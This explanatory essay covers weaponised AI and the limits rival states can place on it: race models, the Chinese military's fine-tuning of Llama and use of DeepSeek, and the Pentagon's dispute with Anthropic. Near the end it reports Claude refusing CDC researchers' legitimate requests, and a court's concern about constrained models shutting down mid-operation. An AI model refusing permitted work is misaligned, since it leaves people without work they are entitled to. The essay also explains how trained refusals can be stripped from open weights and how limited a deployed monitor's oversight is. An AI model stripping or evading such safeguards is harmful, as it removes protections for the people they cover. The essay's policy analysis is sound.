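# Weaponised AI and the Enforcement of Safety Limits Between Rival Powers

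## What it means to constrain a rival's AI

Weaponised AI is artificial intelligence built, altered or used to attack others or gain an advantage over them in a conflict. It may steer a drone, pick out targets in satellite images, look for a way into an enemy's computer networks or help design a pathogen. Companies that sell advanced AI usually forbid such uses in some form, and governments have begun to discuss limits that would bind states. A safety constraint is any such limit on what an AI system will do or what people may do with it. The builder may train it into the system, the company that runs the system may apply it, a contract may state it, or two governments may agree on it. An unconstrained system is one whose builder or operator has deliberately left out or removed such limits. States would like their rivals to accept constraints, but no court or police force has authority over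 both sides.

### What counts as weaponisation

American officials talk about weaponised AI more readily than they define it. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reviews US policy and finds warnings about biological weapons and cyberattacks, and thresholds for chips and computing power, but very little explanation of which harm the thresholds should prevent. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, for example, was motivated by concern about weapons of mass destruction and hacking, but its threshold was the use of more than 10^26 operations to train a model. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added a worldwide framework for exports of chips and models, and within four months it announced that it would rescind the framework because it burdened industry and diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie think the retreat was easy because nobody had specified the harm. They may be right, but the White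 House had changed hands in the meantime, and a new administration might have dropped a well-defined rule just as quickly.

Gupta and Reddie define AI as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain a decisive advantage in conflict, or to make either materially easier. They also count it as weaponised if it has the immediate capability to do these things, whatever its builder intended. This includes a model that can write working attacks on unknown software flaws, but not a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets. They include capability because intent is hard to prove. That is fair, but it has a serious drawback, because a commercial coding assistant good enough to find such flaws counts as weaponised before anyone has attacked anything. Intent is the better guide to who needs constraining,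 while capability is more useful for judging what they could do.

Others doubt that AI should be called a weapon at all. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI is "not itself a weapon" but supports decisions or automates tasks. One practical consequence is that inspectors cannot verify limits on AI by counting it as they would count warheads.

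*Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) defines misuse as deliberate use of a technology in a way that its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. This definition excludes a state that trains its own attack system, because the state is using the system as it intended. Diplomatic talks have left a similar gap around the weaponisation of civilian AI. According to the paper, negotiators of the UN's Global Digital Compact largely excluded the issue because military matters were outside their scope, while the talks on autonomous weapons looked only at what militaries develop.

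### How builders make and run a model

A language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model writes fluently and has absorbed much of what the text contained. In a shorter stage that follows, the builder shapes the model's behaviour by training it on examples of desired answers, or by scoring the model's own answers and reinforcing the good ones. Most refusals ("I can't help with that") come from this later stage.

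To run the model, a computer turns the user's request into numbers, passes them through the weights, gets a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. Training and running a model both use compute, or computing power, which engineers measure in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). For the largest models, it comes from AI chips, specialised processors that companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, so anyone who obtains the finished weights gets the benefit of training without having to supply the compute for it.

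How far a model can be constrained depends mostly on who holds its weights. A hosted model runs on servers the operator controls, so the operator can read and filter users' requests, close accounts or replace the model overnight. With an open-weight model, the builder publishes the weights, and anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and train it further. The builder can't see how those copies are used or recall them. Theft has much the same effect, because a spy who copies a hosted model's weights can run the model without the filters on the operator's servers.

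The technical limits on a model are called safeguards. They include trained refusals, the removal of dangerous material from the training data, and monitoring or blocking by the operator. A hosted model can have all of these. Once the weights are public, only the safeguards created during training remain, and anyone who obtains the weights can alter those through further training.

### Why alignment binds only the willing

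Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that their builders intend. Progress in alignment would not be enough to stop hostile AI, because a hostile system may be doing what its builders intend.

Training reinforces whatever the trainer chooses to reward. The methods a company uses to train its model to refuse requests for malware also let a military cyber unit train a model to write it, and improvements in those methods help both. The builder chooses the limits before applying the methods, so training will reliably produce a system without limits if the builder chooses none.

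There is also little reason to expect states to choose limits that protect their enemies. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. They argue that states that do not put power first will tend to lose influence to those that do, so even aligned systems may bring catastrophe. Separately, Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers have conflated "safety" with "alignment". In engineering, a safe system does not harm the people and things around it, so a missile that hits its intended target is aligned but unsafe.

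A hostile builder will still want some limits. It does not want its hacking software loose in its own networks, and Rendall and colleagues stress that a system which escapes control endangers the state that made it. Rivals may therefore adopt alignment methods out of self-interest. But limits adopted for that reason protect the builder, so its target has to be protected by other means.

### Three questions that people run together

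People arguing about "controlling" hostile AI often confuse three questions. Does a limit still work once a hostile actor has the system? Can others get a rival to observe a limit, and make sure it does? Can they withstand a system with no limits?

Answering one of these questions settles very little about the others. If researchers found a way to make refusals in published weights impossible to remove by retraining, a state with its own chips and engineers would train another model without them. If two governments agreed to cap the largest training runs and could check each other perfectly, the cap would still not cover small systems or specialised datasets. Gupta and Reddie point to the Ukrainian military, which runs models with only millions of weights, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. They also describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese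 origin for training software to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

A defender does not need the attacker's cooperation to withstand an attack. It can repair software flaws, keep critical machines off the network or disperse its missile launchers. These measures may fail, but they work the same way whether the hostile system was stolen, stripped of its safeguards or built from scratch. Defence still matters where safeguards hold and treaties work, because some actors may be bound by neither.

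### Where a limit can sit

A constraint has to sit somewhere, and its strength depends on who can reach it there.

| Where the limit sits | What it consists of | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trained refusals; missing knowledge | Anyone who holds the weights and can retrain them |
| Operator's service | Monitoring, filters, closed accounts | The operator, or a government that can compel it |
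| Licence or contract | Written terms of use | The parties, by agreement; the user, by breaking the terms |
| AI chip | Export rules; tracking or locks in the hardware | The exporting government; a smuggler or a tampering owner |
| Inspected data centre | Checks on what the computers are doing | The host state, by expelling inspectors or moving the work |
| Promise between states | A treaty or declaration | Either state, openly or in secret |
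| Threat | Fear of retaliation or sabotage | The threatened state, by protecting itself; the threatening state, by backing down |

The actor that others want to constrain appears in nearly every row of the right-hand column. The main exception is the operator's service, and that exception disappears when the state runs the servers. A government that sets a limit can also loosen it. In December 2025, as Gupta and Reddie report, the Trump administration authorised sales of powerful Nvidia H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.

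The places also differ in how easily others can see that a limit has been broken. A programmer can retrain a downloaded model on a private machine without anyone noticing, but other states can see when a government expels inspectors. Checking that another party is keeping an agreement is called verification. States can do this from outside, without the other side's consent, by satellite and espionage, which diplomats call national technical means. They can also send inspectors into a facility with the host's consent, which is called on-site inspection. How much verification an agreement needs depends on how badly each side wants to cheat, and researchers disagree about how strong that desire is.

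### Would a rival choose restraint?

A simple game illustrates the dispute. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their AI or race ahead without limits, and neither knows the other's choice. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. A's average payoff is 4*p* if it holds back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, if it races. Holding back is better for A only if 4*p* > 1 + 2*p*, which means A must think B is more than 50% likely to hold back. Both states do best if both hold back, but both will race if they distrust each other enough. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt.

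If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing gives A 1 + 4*p*, which beats the 4*p* from restraint whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 4 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust no longer helps, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still race, for a payoff of 5 instead of 4. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, would give either state a reason to hold back.

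In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is best understood as a trust dilemma. Like those who want America to race, they assume that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and put survival first. They argue that these assumptions give states three reasons not to race. A nuclear-armed rival that saw such an advantage coming might attack to prevent it. A system able to overwhelm the great powers' armies would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. And whoever controlled it could overturn democracy at home. They conclude that a state that understands these risks will hold back if it expects its rival to do the same.

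Whether a state holds back depends heavily on what it expects its rival to do. In one of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It treats Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, so it builds. By the same reasoning, it would hold back if the 20% fell below 10%. The paper's illustrative payoffs require even less confidence in the rival. Each side gets 10 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its victim 0. (The paper prints the two unequal cells in an order that makes sense only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice once the rival is more than about 11% likely to restrain itself. The paper therefore claims that verification could be far from perfect and still work, with inspection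 serving mainly to build trust. But the 11% threshold depends on the payoff of 10, which is an assumption about how much better mutual restraint is.

The opposing view depends just as much on its assumptions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows capability, a state that pauses alone always loses ground, and every state cuts safety to the minimum. This conclusion follows from the formula, but the formula has no term for a catastrophe that strikes both sides. The paper justifies the omission by treating defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a prospective one. This may well be an accurate description of how governments weigh the two.

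*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.) In the model, competitors are more likely to accelerate when the gains from being first exceed the perceived risks of haste. Otherwise, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation as they accumulate.

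The argument therefore depends on how bad a shared disaster would be, and how likely. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a formula for when the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. If disaster is *k* times as bad as winning is good, the change happens once the chance of disaster passes 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% for *k* = 1, 10% for *k* = 9, and 1% for *k* = 99.

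Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already formalised an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), where rivals skimp on safety to get ahead and knowing too much about each other's progress makes disaster likelier. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extend that work by letting the cost of disaster exceed the value of victory. They assume that a racer who wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. If its rival is pausing, a state will pause too when

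$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)q-1$$

Here *C* is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1; *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1; *s* is the racer's chance of avoiding catastrophe, set at 0.85; σ is uncertainty about whether anyone can build the technology; and *q* is the state's chance of losing if both sides behave alike. For evenly matched states (*q* = 0.5), a winner who takes everything (*W* = 1) and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the threshold for *C* is about 1.6, and both states race below it. A companion formula for a state whose rival is racing gives a second threshold of about 8.9, above which each state pauses whatever the other does. Between the two thresholds, the states face the trust dilemma. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8.

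Unequal states stop racing at different values of *C*. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, it will pause even against a racing rival once *C* exceeds about 1, but the laggard will keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.7. A responsible leader can therefore face a rival with a strong incentive to exploit its caution. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion.

In all these models, the cost that matters is the one governments perceive. Roussel and colleagues think it is rising and cite open letters, opinion polls and the new state institutes for AI safety, but these are weak evidence of what a general staff would do. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose a race, expect policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disputes a passage in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former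 OpenAI researcher and a leading advocate of racing, calls hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

Other critics dispute the military premise. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, denies that AGI would let anyone disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, since the defender can use decoys, randomise its movements and take systems offline, and the attacker can never rehearse. If he is right, there is less to gain from racing, which favours restraint. It would also reduce the danger Katzke and Futerman describe, since they derive much of it from the size of the prize. Karl Mueller replies in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, and a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could still provoke an attack. Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster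 and more open race might be more stable, because a long period of guessing about a rival's progress invites miscalculation. Miles Brundage considers the speed itself the hazard, because it rewards cutting corners on safety.

Katzke and Futerman limit their optimism to superintelligence. They concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to tell apart, and they would leave drones, automated cyberwarfare and systems for designing bioweapons to separate agreements. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose earlier work on dual-use technology they rely on, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control and propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones. The trust dilemma is harder to apply to ordinary weapons. A state that strips the refusals from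 a published model to sort targets or write malware runs little risk of losing control of the world and keeps any advantage it gains. Its payoff for racing alone is probably closer to 5 than to 3.

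## The Chinese military's use of published AI models

ChatBIT, an assistant for intelligence work, is the best-documented case of an army adapting a published model. Chinese researchers built it on Llama, a family of language models from the American company Meta. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report, brought it to wide attention on 1 November 2024. Two of ChatBIT's six creators worked for the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The other four came from two Beijing universities.

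### What ChatBIT was

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted a tool for open-source intelligence, or intelligence gathered from public material. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, they explain that existing language models invented facts too often for military use. They collected about 100,000 records of military dialogue online and used them to fine-tune (train further) LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights.

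Fine-tuning can take very little computing power. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) cites the ChatBIT paper when describing low-rank adaptation, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. For example, if one grid of weights in the model measures 5,000 by 5,000, it contains 25 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation adds to it the product of two thin grids, one 5,000 by 8 and the other 8 by 5,000. The researcher then trains only 80,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many as in the original grid.

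Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of word fragments used to train most models, and she doubted that the researchers had achieved much. She may well be right about how much ChatBIT learned from its new data, but the comparison is a little unfair because ChatBIT was built on a model that Meta had already trained on a vast amount of text.

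Press reports exaggerated ChatBIT's performance. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* put it at around 90% of the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. Cheung makes clear that this figure belongs to Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama, which the researchers compared with ChatBIT. ChatBIT beat Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many words and short phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Neither score measures whether the answer is true, and a model fine-tuned on military dialogue would be expected to sound more like a military reference answer than a general chatbot of the same size. The researchers also gave examples, including a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that ChatBIT answered correctly and Vicuna got wrong. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the paper did not specify whether anyone had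 put the model into service.

Other Chinese defence researchers were trying Llama at about the same time. A group at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat, while a second program made moment-to-moment adjustments. Cheung reports that using both raised the simulation's reward score by 25 to 31%. Researchers at the arms manufacturer Norinco explored using a larger Llama model to direct simulated troops in training exercises. Both were research projects and don't show what happens in a real cockpit or headquarters.

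### What the licence did

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids using the model for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", but this policy may not have applied to ChatBIT. Reuters reported that ChatBIT was based on Llama 2, whereas the researchers' abstract gives its base as LLaMA-13B, the name of a first-generation model that Meta released for research and non-commercial use. Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, did not rely on this distinction when she told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and contrary to the company's policy.

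Trained refusals were probably not much of an obstacle either. Meta published both generations as raw text predictors, without the later training that produces most refusals, though it also offered a version of Llama 2 with that training. The abstract does not mention removing safeguards, and the model the researchers used may not have had any.

Only the licence remained, and Cheung calls it a "paper tiger". Meta had little means of enforcing it on a copy in Beijing. The breach came to light because the researchers described it in a Chinese defence journal in June 2024, and a team that kept quiet might never have been noticed. Neither Reuters nor Cheung reports any penalty. Meta also played down the loss. A spokesperson said that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

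A few days later, Meta opened Llama to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors, as Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. Bloomberg reported similar access for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. Fortune (2024) observed that American contractors now had permission to do roughly what ChatBIT's makers had done without it.

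Meta lifted the ban only for some users. The terms for Llama 4, as reproduced in the software licence database ScanCode LicenseDB, still contain the military clause and also prohibit users from removing safety measures. Meta can therefore waive the clause for users it favours, and those beyond the reach of American courts can ignore it. The clause probably restrains law-abiding companies, which have something to lose, but a foreign army is among the users it is least likely to restrain.

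### Reading the tenders

By 2025 Chinese military units had less need of Llama, because two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba (with its Qwen series), had published models good enough for much of the same work. The PLA's interest in these models is visible mainly in its tenders, the public notices inviting companies to bid for work.

The largest study of these notices is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected these from a larger collection using keywords and an OpenAI language model, which also translated them into English. They then read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese originals. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations,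 surveillance and targeting.

The requests vary widely. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a library of fake video, audio, images and text, with tools to swap people's faces and heads. Others sought software to recognise submarines by sonar, help missiles tell a target from background clutter, work out a satellite's orbit, or forecast unrest from news and social media. Probasco and colleagues see a particular interest in countering American strengths at sea and in space.

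The figure of 9,000 counts "AI-related" requests, a category that includes data collection and hardware that might run AI, so it is not a count of AI weapons. Where a space or cyber request was vague, Probasco and colleagues leaned towards including it, and they note that the Chinese word for "target" in some titles may refer only to an object that a sensor should detect. They found no requests for major weapons systems. The sample contains no classified purchases, so it may overstate the PLA's interest in gadgets and understate its interest in weapons. Outsiders cannot easily check the examples, because the notices are no longer online and the study withholds references to individual documents.

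A tender shows that a unit wanted a product, had a budget for it and thought a company might be able to supply it, but not that anyone delivered the product or that it worked. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was running trials and expected some to fail. Contract award notices are better evidence because they show that the buyer chose a supplier, though the supplier may still deliver a system that nobody uses. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines award notices from the same two years. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US* gives its totals as 2,857 notices and 1,560 winning organisations, of which 338 won more than once.

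### DeepSeek in uniform

Later notices name DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 request from a unit in Anhui province for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence. The range had to work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In August 2025 another unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other requests were for DeepSeek to be used in commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and in "psychological attack". McFaul and Bresnick use this evidence to argue for tighter limits on American chip exports, but acknowledge that it cannot show how widely the PLA has adopted AI.

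In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek models. Private firms had won most of the contracts. Dozens is a small share of the notices on the platform, which carries about 25,000 a day, or some 4.5 million in six months at that rate. But the documents show that several parts of the military wanted to try the same model within months of its becoming famous.

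There is much less evidence of actual equipment. TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025), another Reuters investigation, reports that Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle in February 2025 that could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 km/h. Communist Party officials promoted it heavily, but publicity does not show how the vehicle performs in the field. Taipei Times (2025) reports that the PLA invited bids in November 2024 for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but that Reuters could not find out whether anyone had supplied them.

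The most credible account of DeepSeek's use is fairly mundane. A senior engineer who worked on China's J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that his team was using it in aeronautical research. The Jamestown Foundation also studied the Chinese police, who mostly use it to draft documents and do other basic tasks.

A US State Department spokesperson quoted by IBTimes UK said that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The tenders don't show whether this is true, because a contractor can download published weights without DeepSeek's help, just as ChatBIT's makers did not need Meta's. But the move to Chinese models does leave the developer less able to object. Meta had a reason to complain about the PLA's use of its model, whereas a Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse its own government.

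### What is known about Chinese limits

None of this shows that China is building military AI without limits. Its government has publicly called for limits. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper to a UN conference on conventional weapons, arguing that weapon systems using AI should remain under human control. In September 2024, Cheung reports, Lieutenant General He Lei, a former deputy director of the Academy of Military Science, called for UN restrictions on AI in warfare. Cheung thinks ChatBIT, which came partly from the same academy, shows that Beijing has no real interest in reducing the risks. ChatBIT doesn't show this, because a state can want both a weapon and some rules for it. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while building more of them. The harder problem is that public statements reveal very little about the orders a Chinese unit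 works under.

Outsiders learn about safety inside these programmes largely from journal articles, which contain recommendations rather than binding rules. Some of the articles express considerable worry. *类ChatGPT赋能指挥控制的情报提升和情报局限* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), an Academy of Military Science paper on ChatGPT-like tools in command, predicts either large gains in intelligence or "catastrophic consequences". *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2024), from a university of the armed police, includes among its keywords "human in the loop", which means that a person takes part in the decision.

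DeepSeek has attracted similar criticism. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese military researchers complain that its answers are unstable, that it has been tested on too few examples and that it assigns targets too aggressively. Others fear that officers will be unable to explain a lethal decision that originated with a model. Supporters of wider use propose verification, watermarks to trace outputs and stricter login checks. The quality of this literature varies. One article describes DeepSeek's V3 model as a more compact alternative to R1, although the full versions of the two are the same size.

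These complaints suggest that armies have their own reasons to make AI safe, at least in the sense of making it reliable. A commander has no use for an assistant that invents an enemy brigade or a drone that attacks the wrong side. ChatBIT began as an attempt to get more reliable answers. An army adapting a published model may remove its refusal to discuss targets but add access controls, tests and human approval, so the finished system could have more limits than the original.

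However, these limits, like others adopted out of self-interest, protect the army that sets them and not its targets. Part of the reliability that Chinese authorities want is political. *TCPED路径下生成式人工智能对情报工作的影响* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from China's police university, lists "ideological penetration" among the problems of using ChatGPT for intelligence work. Training a model to avoid that risk would make it more obedient to the Party without making it safer for anyone else.

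It is also unclear how cautious the PLA will remain, given its desire to move fast. An earlier CSET study of 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 found that many defence experts feared the PLA was behind the American military in developing and fielding AI. Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA may want machine advice partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement. That motive would conflict with relying on officers' judgement as the system's main safeguard.

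### Drones that choose their targets

Most of the Chinese targeting requests in the CSET study concern finding, identifying and tracking targets, which come before the decision to fire. Ukraine and Russia may have gone further. Christopher Kirchhoff, a co-founder of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit who now works for the American company Scale AI, told Deng in *AI武器化 美中衝突機率更高* that since 2025 both armies have allowed unmanned systems to open fire by themselves after detecting a target. The software identifies tanks, trenches or communications equipment in camera images.

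This is one man's account, and he does not identify the units or weapons, or say how often this happens. He also wrongly says that drones were previously used only for surveillance, when both armies were using them to drop explosives long before 2025. But if he is right about the new authority, two armies at war have each given up human approval of individual shots by changing only their own orders and software. An enemy would struggle to detect such a change, because a drone that needs permission to fire can look the same as one that does not.

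## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, refused to let the Pentagon use them in weapons that fire without human approval. Anthropic was better placed to defend a limit than Meta had been with the Chinese army, because the Pentagon had accepted Claude on Anthropic's terms, wanted to keep using it, and was subject to the same courts. Even so, Anthropic could not make the Pentagon keep the limit and could only refuse to supply Claude without it. American judges disagree about whether the government could lawfully punish the company for refusing.

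### What the terms covered

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, describes the arrangement in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

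Both prohibitions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Once Anthropic has handed over a model, it can't see the Pentagon's requests, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block requests. In this respect Claude Gov is closer to an open-weight model than to an ordinary hosted one. Anthropic would probably never have found out if the Pentagon had secretly broken the terms.

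For a long time the Pentagon did not object to the terms. Its security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth extended this demand to every contract for AI services, telling officials in a memorandum on the department's "AI-first" strategy to include "any lawful use" language.

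Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for use in autonomous weapons, where mistakes could be so grave. This objection applies to current models and would weaken if later ones proved reliable.

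Amodei's objection to surveillance was more fundamental. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would offer little protection. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The surveillance exception did not protect foreigners. The weapons exception could have protected people on both sides of a war, but it still let the Pentagon use Claude to help choose targets as long as a person made the decision to fire.

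Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats conflicted, as Lin later pointed out, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

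### From the announcement to the determination

President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

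Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, four days after announcing it. The reasons came from a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, in which Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had risen when the company insisted on its terms, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On the morning of 4 March he sent Amodei a new draft of the contract with the words "I think we are very close here." That week, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

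### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court. Congress wrote the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it worried in 2010 that global supply chains left military networks open to attack. The law defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function ..." a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA, has similar wording, but it refers to a person rather than an adversary and ends its list with "otherwise manipulate".

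Lin provisionally blocked the Section 3252 designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining justification was that it distrusted Anthropic, and Lin traced that distrust to the company's public criticism of the department. She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a hearing before penalising it, and misapplied a law about saboteurs to a company that was not one. She also found no authority for Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. But she stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

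In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the challenge. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interference with military procurement during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

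Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how this ruling is compatible with Lin's. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under FASCSA without intending harm. It did not dispute that Section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. Anthropic had argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words before it, which describe sabotage and malice. The majority resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, agreed with Anthropic that FASCSA requires malicious intent.

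The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Hegseth had punished Anthropic for its criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that he had removed it for refusing a contract term. Hegseth's announcement, which accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", supports Lin's finding. Michael's email of 4 March supports both sides. Lin took it as a sign that he did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur, but it also suggests that the Pentagon would have overlooked the criticism if Anthropic had signed.

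### The refusals as evidence

Much of the majority's case concerned what Claude might do in an emergency. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The main example came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Claude had refused some researchers' requests in 2025. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. Still, the episode shows that training can produce refusals that get in the way of legitimate work, and a unit under fire can't wait for the developer to fix them as a laboratory can.

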